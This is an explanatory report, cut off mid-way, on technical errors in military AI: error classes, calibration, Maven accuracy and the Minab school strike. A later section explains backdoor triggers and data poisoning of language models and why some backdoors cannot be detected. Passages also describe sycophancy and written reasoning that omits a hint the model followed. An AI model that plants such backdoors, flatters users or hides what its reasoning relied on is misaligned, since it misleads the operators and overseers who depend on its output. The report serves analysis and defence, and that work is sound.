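# Technical errors in military AI: their kinds, how each can be detected, and which governance measures address them

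## What kinds of technical error can occur in a military AI system?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that would otherwise require human perception or judgement, such as finding vehicles in satellite photographs, tracking aircraft on radar, steering drones, ranking targets and summarising intelligence. A technical error occurs when a fault in the system's software, its data or the signals it receives causes it to give its user false information or miss something it should have reported. An officer who relies on the system's output may then order a strike on the wrong building, or hold fire during a real attack.

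Much of this software is for *decision support*. It analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human who decides, but does not fire weapons itself. Commanders want such systems because they must combine a lot of information quickly before life-and-death decisions, according to *AI for Military Decision Making*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The best-known example is the American Maven Smart System. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 as a narrow experiment to help analysts search drone footage, as Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) recounts, and it has since grown into a platform for targeting and battle management. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Center for Strategic and International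 Studies. At that pace, people probably could not re-examine the evidence behind every target by hand.

Autonomous weapons select and engage targets without human input at the time. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) points out that they have existed for decades, though the early ones were simple and tightly constrained.

### From sensor to decision

In a hypothetical case, a satellite photographs a long shed beside a railway, and a military wants to know whether the vehicles outside are rocket launchers.

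The observation itself can be wrong. Cloud may hide half the yard, or the enemy may have parked inflatable dummies there. A drone over the same yard has similar problems with its camera. It also relies on a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS, to determine its position, and an opponent can jam the signal (drown it out) or spoof it (replace it with a false one).

Someone may interfere with a satellite image on its way to the ground and then to analysts, which sometimes passes through a commercial supplier. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes a hypothetical attack in which an attacker slips AI-generated satellite images into the commercial supply chain an opponent relies on. The opponent's analysts cannot verify the images, and commanders underestimate the forces in an area.

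Next, software compares the picture with stored records, which may cover what each building is used for, which sites are off limits and what each type of weapon looks like on radar. These records may be out of date, for example if a building has changed hands since they were entered.

Next, a model may search the image for objects. Militaries also buy object detection from companies. Taylor (2025) reports in *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* that the satellite company Maxar won a contract to detect aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars for a US intelligence agency, with results due within hours of each image. Other models combine the detections with data from other sources. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a system that combines intercepted communications, satellite imagery and social media posts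 into a ranked target list. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. If the target is about to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only the aircraft already in the area. A mistake in the first identification carries through all of these steps.

A person reviews the result on a screen. Maven's map outlines potential targets in yellow, and friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, according to the newsletter item *Maven, a System That Analyzes Satellite Data to Identify Targets*. The outline reduces a photograph, a database entry and a model score to one shape. Unless the software also shows their dates and origins, the reviewer has little besides the outline to judge by.

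Air and missile defence follows a similar sequence, but faster. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management Aids* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, divides an engagement into four functions: sense, communicate, engage, and kill assessment. Sensing includes detecting, tracking and identifying an object. In the study's simulation, the defence keeps launching interceptors until kill assessment confirms a kill, so a false confirmation would stop the launches while the missile was still in the air.

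### Five classes of error

Errors on this path fall into five classes according to where something false first enters.

- A *model error* is a wrong output from an untampered AI model whose inputs were correct. Example: a model that learned to recognise launchers from summer photographs labels a snow-covered timber lorry as a launcher.
- A *tampered model* is a model whose behaviour someone has deliberately altered through its training data or its parameters (the numbers that determine its outputs). Example: a bribed contractor labels every training picture of a launcher with a white stripe as "bus", and the finished model overlooks all launchers with that stripe.
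- A *reference-data error* is a wrong or outdated entry in a database that the system treats as true. Example: the database lists the shed as an army depot three years after a furniture firm bought it. (The 2026 strike at Minab, in Iran, raised the question of such an error in earnest.)
- A *sensor error* is false or distorted input from a ground, sea or airborne sensor, whether by fault, natural cause or deception. Example: a coastal radar reports a low-flying missile where there is a flock of geese.
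- A *satellite-signal error* is false or distorted information from a satellite, which may be a navigation signal, a missile-warning detection or an image. Example: a transmitter near a border broadcasts false GPS signals, and a patrol boat's display puts the boat twelve kilometres from its real position.

If someone alters a message in transit, the error is classified by the message's source, so the forged photographs in the supply chain are a satellite-signal error. Satellite-signal errors form a separate class because one false signal can mislead many users at once, and none of those users can physically inspect the satellite.

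A model error and a tampered model are harder to tell apart in practice, because a launcher that the system fails to report looks the same either way. An adversary can also tamper with a model without breaking into the system. Cruz and colleagues give the example of an adversary who repeatedly sends small swarms of harmless drones towards a defence system that learns from experience. Once the system has learned to class such swarms as harmless, the adversary sends an armed one. Every sensor reading was accurate, but this is still a tampered model because the adversary altered the training data by sending the harmless swarms.

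### Why "AI" is too broad a word

All five classes involve "the AI", and the word covers machinery of very different kinds.

An *image classifier* takes a picture and returns a label, usually with a score. It is typically vulnerable to *distribution shift*, a difference between the data on which a model was trained and the conditions in which it is used. *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023), a map of risks for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives the example of a model trained on thousands of images of ships that still fails to recognise one when the weather changes. The size of a training set can also be misleading. The maker of a South Korean anti-tank missile advertises target recognition trained on more than 800,000 frames, which Wood and colleagues calculate would make less than ten hours of film at cinema speed. The comparison is rough because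 hand-picked stills vary far more than successive frames of a film.

*Tracking software* joins successive radar or camera detections into the path of one object and predicts where it will be next. It can work without machine learning. It can lose an object, or produce a confused picture when several arrive together. Cruz and colleagues list these failures separately from misidentification.

A *language model* generates text by predicting likely continuations. Its characteristic failure is *confabulation*, often called hallucination, in which it produces a fluent but false statement. *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (2026) cites a CNN report that one such error led US forces to prepare to intercept a Chinese ship. Vendors sometimes claim to have solved the problem. The company behind iFinder, a search and text tool used by the German armed forces, says its chatbot cannot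 hallucinate because it draws on validated internal data. Wood and colleagues reject this claim, arguing that good data may make the answers more reliable but the model still produces a probable continuation, whether or not it is true.

A criticism or a test that suits one of these systems may therefore be useless for another. Wood and colleagues compare facial recognition, where the concerns are false matches and bias over people's appearance, with software that scans intercepted Russian speech. Appearance is irrelevant to the speech software, but a model poorly trained in the dialect may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. Large platforms combine several kinds of system. Palantir's MetaConstellation, for instance, has vision models, text analysis, alerts that follow rules set by the user, and a plain-language interface on top, so an investigator who knows only that "the AI was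 wrong" does not know which part to examine.

### False positives and false negatives

A *false positive* is a detection of something that is not there, such as a lorry reported as a launcher. A *false negative* is a failure to detect something that is there. In most detection systems, designers can trade one for the other by changing the score the model must reach before it raises an alert. A higher required score reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

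The numbers can mislead even when they are correct. Suppose 10,000 vehicles cross a region and 100 of them are launchers. A model flags 95 of the 100 launchers, and also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 other vehicles, which makes 198. It has classified 98% of all vehicles correctly. Yet the share of its alerts that are right is

95 / (95 + 198) ≈ 0.32,

so two alerts out of three point at the wrong vehicle. The rarer the target, the worse this ratio gets at the same error rates. Any human reviewer has to find the 198 mistakes among 293 alerts, and the five launchers that the model missed never reach the reviewer at all.

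Whether a false negative or a false positive is worse depends on the task. In missile defence, a false negative can let a warhead land, and a false positive can lead the defenders to shoot down one of their own aircraft. The same cause can produce both kinds of error. In a scenario where drones attack a ship, Cruz and colleagues describe how faulty training data leads both to an attack getting through and to an attack on someone who was not hostile.

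### Who can notice an error, and when

Engineers have long examined machines by listing how each part can fail, what causes the failure, how someone can detect it, and which control would limit the damage. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts this method to AI. An error's *detectability* is whether anyone can notice it.

Technical errors differ in who can notice them. It may be the operator at the screen, others in the operator's organisation, such as testers, database managers and investigators, or another state. The organisation usually consists of several groups that see different things. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, who study how AI enters the military, distinguish developers, integrators and users, and argue that integrators get too little attention. An integrator who connects a purchased model to a military's own databases may be the only person who ever looks at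 both.

The chance of correcting an error also depends on whether someone checks for it before deployment, during use, or afterwards. An outdated record can sit on a server for months, and a clerk with a recent photograph could correct it in that time, but an operator with ninety seconds to decide probably could not.

An operator can also notice that an output is wrong without knowing why. A navigator who sees the ship's symbol on dry land knows that something is wrong, but a spoofed signal, a broken receiver and a bad chart would all produce the same display. Other states are usually even less able to identify the cause. Puscas describes a hypothetical surveillance drone that strays across a tense border because its vision-based navigation fails over cluttered terrain. The neighbouring state can easily detect the drone but cannot tell that it crossed by mistake.

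### Other ways of sorting the errors

The first half of Puscas's map covers risks of the technology, divided into unintended failures (safety), deliberate attacks (cybersecurity) and problems in how people work with the machine. The second half covers the global security risks of miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. Consequences between states take up half the map because she drew it up to prepare talks on *confidence-building measures*, steps by which states reduce mistrust or misunderstanding. She also summarises two other taxonomies. One, published in 2020 by RAND, an American research organisation, sorts risks by the kind of harm (ethical and legal, operational, strategic). The other, a British taxonomy from 2023, sorts them by the stage of a system's life at which they arise. In a 2023 brief for CSET, Hoffman and Kim sort risks by the route to escalation, which can be accidental,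 inadvertent or deliberate.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), give three reasons a system may depart from its operators' intent: adversarial compromise, misalignment (the system has learned a subtly wrong objective, such as preferring targets that are easy to confirm over targets that matter), and institutional failure, such as excessive trust or the loss of human skills. The memo warns at the outset about corrupt or outdated data, but its list of failure modes has no category for unintentional errors in a database. It also groups poisoned training data and spoofed sensor readings under adversarial compromise. The same adversary may well be responsible for both, but they require different checks. Poisoned data call for an inspection of the model's origins before deployment, while spoofed readings call for a second, independent sensor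 during use.

Wood and colleagues sort errors by system and use, from decision support and autonomous weapons through maintenance and refuelling to office work, and do not claim that their list is complete. They note that an intelligence tool and a target-recommending tool can make the same mistake, and that it is more dangerous in one than in the other only because of how the output is used. Sorting by use therefore helps to judge how bad an error would be. The five classes help to find the error, because the place where it entered determines which sources to compare, such as a database entry with a recent photograph, or a GPS position with a radar fix on the coast.

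This division has its own drawbacks. It puts a broken radar and a deceived one in the same class, although the first needs a technician and the second may need a military response. It leaves out ordinary software bugs, such as one that draws a symbol in the wrong place. The term "model error" also assumes that there is a right answer. There is one when the question is whether a vehicle is a launcher, but there may not be one when the question is whether a commander should strike tonight. A model's tendency towards escalation, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways count as a failure, therefore fits the class awkwardly.

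Real incidents often involve more than one kind of error. For example, an outdated database entry might list a shed as a depot, and a classifier might then mistake a lorry outside it for a launcher, so that each error seems to confirm the other.

The five classes of technical error exclude human misuse of a correct output. Puscas notes that accidents can happen while a system performs exactly as its designers wanted, and in those cases the system contains no error to detect. Misuse can still worsen the effects of a technical error. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can let an error of any of the five classes affect a decision, and better sensors or cleaner databases do not remove this bias.

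## Why can a model be wrong without showing any sign of it?

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile struck a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot air-defence battery protecting the air base there never engaged the Scud because its computer was searching the wrong part of the sky. The cause was an ordinary software error not involving AI, so it falls outside the five classes. Engineers could calculate this error to four decimal places, which nobody can do for the errors of a neural network.

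GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, explains how the Patriot system tracked a missile. When the radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. It then searched only the range gate, a window around that point. If the object appeared there, the system treated it as a Scud.

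The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer multiplied this count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, just as one third does in decimal notation, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, a short article from July 1992, calculates that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), about one part in a million too small. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, so its time was off by

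360,000 s × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.3433 s.

GAO's table gives the resulting shift of the window as 687 metres, which implies a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour given elsewhere in the report, the shift would be about 575 metres. Either shift would have made the system lose a Scud, since GAO estimated that this happened once the window had moved about 137 metres, after some 20 hours of running.

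Skeel noticed that a slow clock does not fully explain the miss. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both readings are slow by the same fraction, the error almost vanishes when the computer subtracts one from the other. The error remained at Dhahran because programmers had written a more accurate time conversion but inserted it in only some of the about half a dozen places where the program needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one.

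Two weeks before the strike, on 11 February, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the window had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The Army released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have set the clock back to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike.

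Investigators could identify the exact fault afterwards. GAO staff examined the machine instructions that caused it, calculated the drift for different running times, and repeated the key calculations to check that the Army's correction worked.

### Correct arithmetic, wrong answer

Most image-recognition software and all of today's well-known chatbots are neural networks. A neural network turns its input into an output through a long series of calculations, mostly multiplications and additions. It may have millions or billions of parameters, which include the numbers it multiplies by. A training program, not a person, sets the parameters by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs fit the training examples.

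Suppose such a network labels a timber lorry as a rocket launcher. Engineers can rerun the calculation on the same image and get the same label, but they will not find a faulty step, because all the arithmetic was correct. With the Patriot, they could compare the stored number with 0.1 and see the difference. They cannot check a network this way, because no document specifies what the four-millionth parameter of a vehicle classifier should be, and the wrong label depends on many parameters together. Retraining the network on more pictures of timber lorries may correct the label, but it also changes parameters that affect how the network labels buses and tanks, so engineers have to test those again.

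### What a score of 94% means

An image classifier first calculates a raw score for each class it has learned. Most classifiers then convert these scores into shares that add up to 1, using a formula called *softmax*. If the raw scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the share of class i is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₖ)),

where e is about 2.718 and k is the number of classes.

A classifier with three classes, "launcher", "lorry" and "bus", might give an image the raw scores 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The share for "launcher" is 54.6 / 58.3 ≈ 0.94, so the screen may show "launcher, 94%".

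An object that the model scores as 94% "launcher" could still be a combine harvester, because the formula has to divide 100% among "launcher", "lorry" and "bus", with no option for "none of these". The 94% therefore only means that "launcher" scored well ahead of the other two classes. Developers can add an "other" class, but this only helps with objects that resemble the pictures they used to train it.

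Softmax also discards the overall level of the raw scores. It depends only on the differences between them, so scores of 0, −3 and −4 produce the same 94% as 4, 1 and 0. In many classifiers, low scores for every class suggest that the image does not look much like anything in the training data, but an analyst who sees only the percentage cannot tell whether the scores were low.

### A change of angle

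An Air Force test shows how far a model's reported confidence can exceed its accuracy. The Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports Major General Daniel Simpson's 2021 description of the test. An experimental target-recognition program first worked with a slanting view of one surface-to-surface missile. It then had to find several missiles in data from a second sensor, which looked almost straight down. According to Simpson, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, while it reported 90% confidence.

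This is a case of distribution shift, and Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator whom the article cites, calls such systems brittle and says they fail this way when too many training images share one vantage point. Makers of driverless cars can collect more pictures of pedestrians from every side, but an air force cannot easily do the same with Chinese or Russian missiles. It may have a huge archive of overhead images but very few from other angles. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images generated from real ones. These can supply new angles, but if developers are wrong about how a missile looks from the side, the model will learn their mistake.

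Simpson's figures come from a general's spoken summary of one test, and he did not say whether "accurate" referred to missed missiles, false detections or both. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) exaggerates the result by describing the 25% as performance in real conditions, although Simpson was talking about a test of an experimental program. The test does show that a model's confidence can stay high when its accuracy falls sharply, so an operator who used the confidence score to decide what to double-check would have had no reason to check these detections.

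### Measuring whether confidence is deserved

*Calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Among all the cases in which a well-calibrated model reports 90%, about 90% are correct. To measure this, testers run the model on images whose correct labels they know, sort the results into groups by reported confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A common summary is the *expected calibration error*:

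ECE = sum over all groups of (share of cases in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images. It reports about 95% confidence for 600 of them and gets 540 right, which is 90%. It reports about 70% for the other 400 and gets 240 right, which is 60%. The calibration error is

0.6 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.70| = 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07,

so its confidence is off by seven percentage points on average. If every detection in Simpson's test had carried the same 90%, the figure would have been 65 points.

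Developers can often improve calibration without retraining the model. One simple method is to divide all the raw scores by the same number before applying softmax. Dividing 4, 1 and 0 by two gives 2, 0.5 and 0, and the share for "launcher" drops from 94% to 74%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the model makes the same mistakes as before, but with lower confidence. Developers choose the divisor by testing different values on labelled images, and one that suits oblique images may be wrong for overhead ones.

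A useless model can also have a good calibration score. In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which were launchers, a model that gave every vehicle a 1% chance of being a launcher would be perfectly calibrated but would never pick one out. The score is also an average, so a model may do well overall while being badly overconfident about snow-covered vehicles, if the test included few of them.

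### Flagging unfamiliar images

Because the percentage alone is a poor guide, researchers have developed *out-of-distribution detection*, a set of methods for recognising inputs that differ from the training data. The simplest method flags an input when the model's highest percentage is low, so it would miss the combine harvester, whose highest percentage was 94%.

Other methods use information that softmax discards. One adds up the exponentials of the raw scores and takes the logarithm. This gives about 4.1 for scores of 4, 1 and 0, and about 0.1 for scores of 0, −3 and −4, so software could flag the second image even though both show 94%. Another method measures how far the network's internal calculations for a new image are from those for the training images. A third trains several networks separately and flags an image when their outputs differ. This works less well if they all learned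 from the same summer photographs, because they may then give a snow-covered lorry the same wrong label. That would be a *common-mode error*, a single fault that makes several supposedly independent checks fail at once.

All of these methods need a threshold, which creates extra work for analysts. If developers set it so that 5% of familiar images also trigger a flag, analysts will have about 500 extra images to check for every 10,000 ordinary vehicles. Developers also have to test the method on unfamiliar images, which they choose themselves. A picture of a fish is generally easier to flag than one of a civilian crane lorry that looks a lot like a launcher, but the lorry is the more dangerous case. Finally, a flag only indicates that an image is unusual, so the model can mislabel an ordinary image without triggering one.

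### How accurate is Maven?

Few accuracy figures have been published for object recognition in Maven, the US targeting platform, and they come from different tests. The earliest is from December 2017, when the project team sent its first algorithm to the Middle East to analyse video from ScanEagle drones. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reports that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began.

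The figures now quoted most often come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to The Kyiv Independent's summary, soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, with Maven dropping to 30% in snow. Air Force Times attributes the figures to Pentagon data and says more broadly that Maven identifies "objects" with about 60% accuracy, falling below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The narrower wording is safer, because a test on tanks does not show how well a system recognises buildings or boats.

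Maven's 60% figure for tanks is ambiguous. If it means that Maven finds 60 out of 100 tanks, the main problem is missed tanks. If it means that 60 out of 100 objects Maven labels as tanks are tanks, the main problem is false detections, and the figure would change with how common tanks were in the test images. The 84% figure for soldiers shows that human analysts make mistakes too, but their accuracy in snow is not given alongside Maven's. The drop from 80% in 2017 to 60% in 2024 does not show that Maven got worse, because the first figure is for drone video in the Middle East and the second is for tanks in several kinds of imagery.

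Other reports describe similar problems but don't give comparable numbers. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm in war, lists snow, dense foliage and decoys as known difficulties, along with desert terrain where weather can quickly change the landscape. This report classifies a decoy that fools the camera as a sensor error, because the input itself is deceptive. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Livingstone that automatic targeting on the front line in Ukraine catches fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He considers the technology effective against targets that haven't been hidden.

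The Pentagon and Palantir, the main contractor, declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war with Iran (Al-Monitor, 2026), so commentators in 2026 were still relying on figures from 2024. Developers may well have improved the models since then. The scale of use makes the lack of data more serious. Three weeks into the war, US forces were striking 300 to 500 targets a day, and misidentifying just 1% of them would mean three to five wrong targets daily.

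### Fluent text and false statements

Language models also use softmax, but their classes are words and parts of words. At each step, the model assigns a share to every possible next piece of text, the software picks one, and the process repeats. The shares measure how well each piece would continue the text so far. If the training text contains the answer many times, the likeliest continuation is usually true. Otherwise, some continuation is still the likeliest, but it may be false. If an analyst asks which regiment uses a little-known airfield, the model may well give a regiment number that merely sounds right.

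A model confabulates when it invents a detail and presents it as fact. An invented regiment number can appear in the same even tone as a correct one, whereas a human who guesses often hesitates or adds "I think".

An answer can also be wrong because it leaves something out. In the summer of 2025, teams in a US Air Force experiment called DASH-2 had to match weapons and aircraft to targets. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human operators took 16 minutes to produce three. Not all ten would have worked. Major General Robert Claude gave the example of a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without considering that the weather was cloudy. That plan need not have contained anything invented, although the headline calls such errors hallucinations. Each part could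 be accurate, and an officer would have to notice that the weather check was missing. The article does not specify whether the tools used language models.

The next experiment, DASH-3, went much better. According to Nellis Air Force Base, 97% of the best software's plans were viable, compared with 48% of those made by humans, who took about 19 minutes. The Air Force team also said it observed no hallucinations (Breaking Defense, 2026). This is evidence against the assumption that adding AI to planning must add errors. The evidence is limited because the figures compare the best of the competing systems with the human plans in general, and because the Air Force was reporting on its own experiment.

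### Different answers to the same question

A language model can give different answers to the same question, and a user who asks only once will not find out. This variation comes partly from a setting called *temperature*. Software divides the model's raw scores for possible next words by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature favours the most likely word more strongly. At zero, the software always picks that word.

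A model's output can still vary at a low temperature. Suppose two possible next words have raw scores of 2.0 and 1.9. Dividing by a temperature of 0.2 turns these into 10 and 9.5, which gives the words probabilities of about 62% and 38%. If one word is "withdraw" and the other is "reinforce", the rest of the recommendation may depend on which one the model picks.

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) measured how much language models' answers vary. They gave five models a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait and asked each for advice to the US president. The models could answer in their own words, whereas earlier studies had given models a fixed list of actions. The researchers ran 20 simulations per model. For each simulation, they collected 20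 answers at a sampling temperature of 1 and compared all 190 pairs.

The researchers compared the answers using a measure that represents each word as a list of numbers reflecting its context, and then compares the words of two texts. A score of 0 means the texts are identical, and a score of 1 usually means they are unrelated. The researchers first tested the measure on texts they had altered on purpose. The average score was 0.08 when they replaced words with synonyms, 0.17 when they rearranged sentences, and 0.37 when they changed the meaning. They therefore took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in meaning.

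Each of the five models gave answers that differed in meaning, and GPT-4's differed the most. One pair of GPT-4's answers scored 0.73 for inconsistency. The first recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more personnel for now. The second recommended a hotline between the two countries, 200 million dollars for automated defence systems, and permission for naval crews to use non-lethal force. Inconsistency fell when the researchers added a specific incident for the models to respond to, possibly because there were fewer reasonable responses. For most of the models, replacing the countries' names with colours made little difference.

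They also tested sensitivity to wording by writing 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning and setting the temperature to zero, so that any differences had to come from the wording. The answers varied more than one would expect from texts with the same meaning. The abstract suggests that rewording can cause more inconsistency than temperature does, but the detailed results are weaker. For most of the models, rewording had about the same effect as a temperature of 0.2, and far less than a temperature of 1. Bigger changes, such as a different crisis or a different role for the model, mostly had an effect similar to temperatures of 0.6 to 0.8.

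These scores do not carry over to current systems, because the models date from 2023 and 2024, four of the five came from OpenAI, and the researchers used one main scenario. Inconsistency is also different from error, since two experienced advisers might recommend different things in the same crisis, both with good reasons. But an officer who receives only one recommendation may assume the model would give it every time, when a second attempt would have produced a different one.

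Two studies cited by Shrivastava and colleagues found that inconsistent answers can indicate confabulation. Software can ask the model the same question ten times and flag the answer if the regiment number keeps changing. This check fails when the model repeats a false statement every time, for example because the statement was common in its training text.

A language model's answer can also be wrong because of *sycophancy*, its tendency to agree with what the user appears to think. Models probably learn this in part because developers train them on human ratings, and people often give higher ratings to answers they agree with. An analyst who writes "confirm that this shed is a depot" may therefore get a different reply from one who writes "what is this shed used for?" The error is especially hard to notice because the analyst expected the answer and has little reason to question it. Asking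 the same leading question ten times may not reveal the error either, since all ten replies could agree with the analyst.

### Do explanations reveal the cause?

Operators could spot bad outputs much more easily if they could see why a model produced them. For image classifiers, developers can produce a heat map that marks the parts of the picture that affected the score most. One way is to cover a small part of the image, run the classifier again, and record how much the score changes. Heat maps can expose crude mistakes. For example, if the score for "launcher" depends mainly on the railway beside the vehicle, the classifier has probably learned that launchers tend to stand near railways.

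A heat map that highlights the vehicle is much less informative. The classifier may have responded to the shape of the launch tubes, or to a pattern of shadows that timber on a lorry would also produce, and the map would look the same in both cases. The map could therefore reassure an analyst that a wrong label is correct. Different methods can also produce different maps for the same image, and analysts usually have no independent record of what caused the classification to compare them with.

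Language models can write out their reasoning, which often helps them reach a better answer and lets a reader check the steps for false facts or bad arithmetic. But a model generates this text in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that it describes the calculation that produced the answer. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question and seeing whether the answer changes. In such tests, models have often followed the hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

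According to Air Force Times, Maven uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer can check whether the draft cites the right rules and whether its facts match the evidence, but the draft is still weak evidence of why a target ranked highly. If the ranking was based on a wrong identification, a well-written justification would probably repeat the mistake and make it more convincing.

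Explanations are therefore best treated as claims to check. An explanation that cites a particular photograph or intercepted message is useful because an analyst can examine that source. A statement that a site "matches known patterns of military activity" gives the analyst nothing to verify.

### Models that someone has altered

A tampered model can be even harder to recognise than one that is wrong by accident, because whoever altered it wanted it to pass inspection. The typical case is a *backdoor*, a hidden condition that makes the model behave in a way the attacker chose. The input that sets it off is called a *trigger*. In the earlier example of the bribed contractor, the trigger was a white stripe on a launcher. The model works normally on all other images, so it will do well on an accuracy test that includes no striped launchers.

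An attacker may not need to control much of the training data. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) that included some malicious documents (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The number of malicious documents needed for an attack stayed nearly constant, so their share of the largest dataset was roughly one fortieth of their share of the smallest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to attack. The same pattern appeared in *fine-tuning*, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a particular job.

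A military could therefore be wrong to assume that a huge training set makes a few bad documents harmless by diluting them. The finding does not cover the largest current models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. It also does not establish how easily an attacker could get documents past developers' data filters.

Inspecting a finished model may not reveal a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, for some backdoors, no feasible amount of computation can distinguish the altered model from a clean one. The proof has two parts, which differ in what the inspector can see.

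The first part applies to any model, but it assumes the inspector can only give the model inputs and observe its outputs. It relies on the security of digital signatures, which let computers verify that a message comes from its stated sender. Cryptographers widely believe, but have not proved, that nobody can feasibly forge a good digital signature. If they are right, testing the model's behaviour will not reveal the backdoor.

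In the second part, the inspector can examine everything, including the parameters and the training data. This result is narrower because it covers only models trained with a method called random features and assumes that the attacker controlled the random numbers used in training. The paper concludes that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible. This fairly describes what an inspector can guarantee in the worst case, but it does not mean that every backdoor is undetectable or that anyone has put an undetectable one into a military system.

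A recent preprint, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), is more encouraging for defenders. It considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples, as the bribed contractor did. It argues that if a certain number of labelled examples is enough to train the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the same number can run the same training procedure and recover the trigger. If the trigger is too complicated to learn from examples, the model cannot learn it either, and the attack fails. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this pattern, and none produced a backdoor that was both effective and impossible to recover.

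The preprint does not contradict the earlier proof, because Goldwasser and co-authors assume an attacker with more control over training. A buyer who bought only the labelled images and trained the model itself therefore has a better chance of reconstructing a backdoor than one who bought a finished model.

Existing tools try to find the trigger without examples of it. Several search for a change to the input that makes the model switch to a suspicious output, and others look for unusual patterns in the network's internal calculations. They can recover some triggers. In one of Kaneko's experiments, labels from an existing tool were good enough to reconstruct moderately complex triggers, but more complex triggers required more examples. If such a search finds nothing, the model may be clean, or it may have a kind of trigger that the tool does not look for.

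Kaneko's guarantee also assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger. The preprint is about reconstructing a trigger, not discovering that a model has one. According to Kaneko, such examples in practice come from teams that deliberately attack the model to find its weaknesses, or from the analysis of an incident. If a military's testers never thought to photograph a launcher with a white stripe, its first examples might come from launchers that the model had already missed in combat.

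## What happens when the stored data are wrong or out of date?

An accurate model that nobody has tampered with can still recommend the wrong target if it relies on a wrong record. Such a reference-data error is the most likely explanation for the American strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the site during the school day. US databases still listed it as a military facility, although children had studied there for years.

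The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility or released its inquiry. The fullest account of the inquiry comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, whose report the Los Angeles Times also published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

Reported death tolls range from more than 150 to at least 175. Bloomberg's figure is more than 150, including at least 123 children. The prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156 in early April. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, lists these victims as 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, the unborn child of one teacher, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites the investigative outlet Drop Site News for at least 156 dead, 120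 of them children, though Drop Site may have taken these numbers from the prosecutor. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gives over 170. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* and Crootof (2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, both give at least 175.

### How the school stayed on the target list

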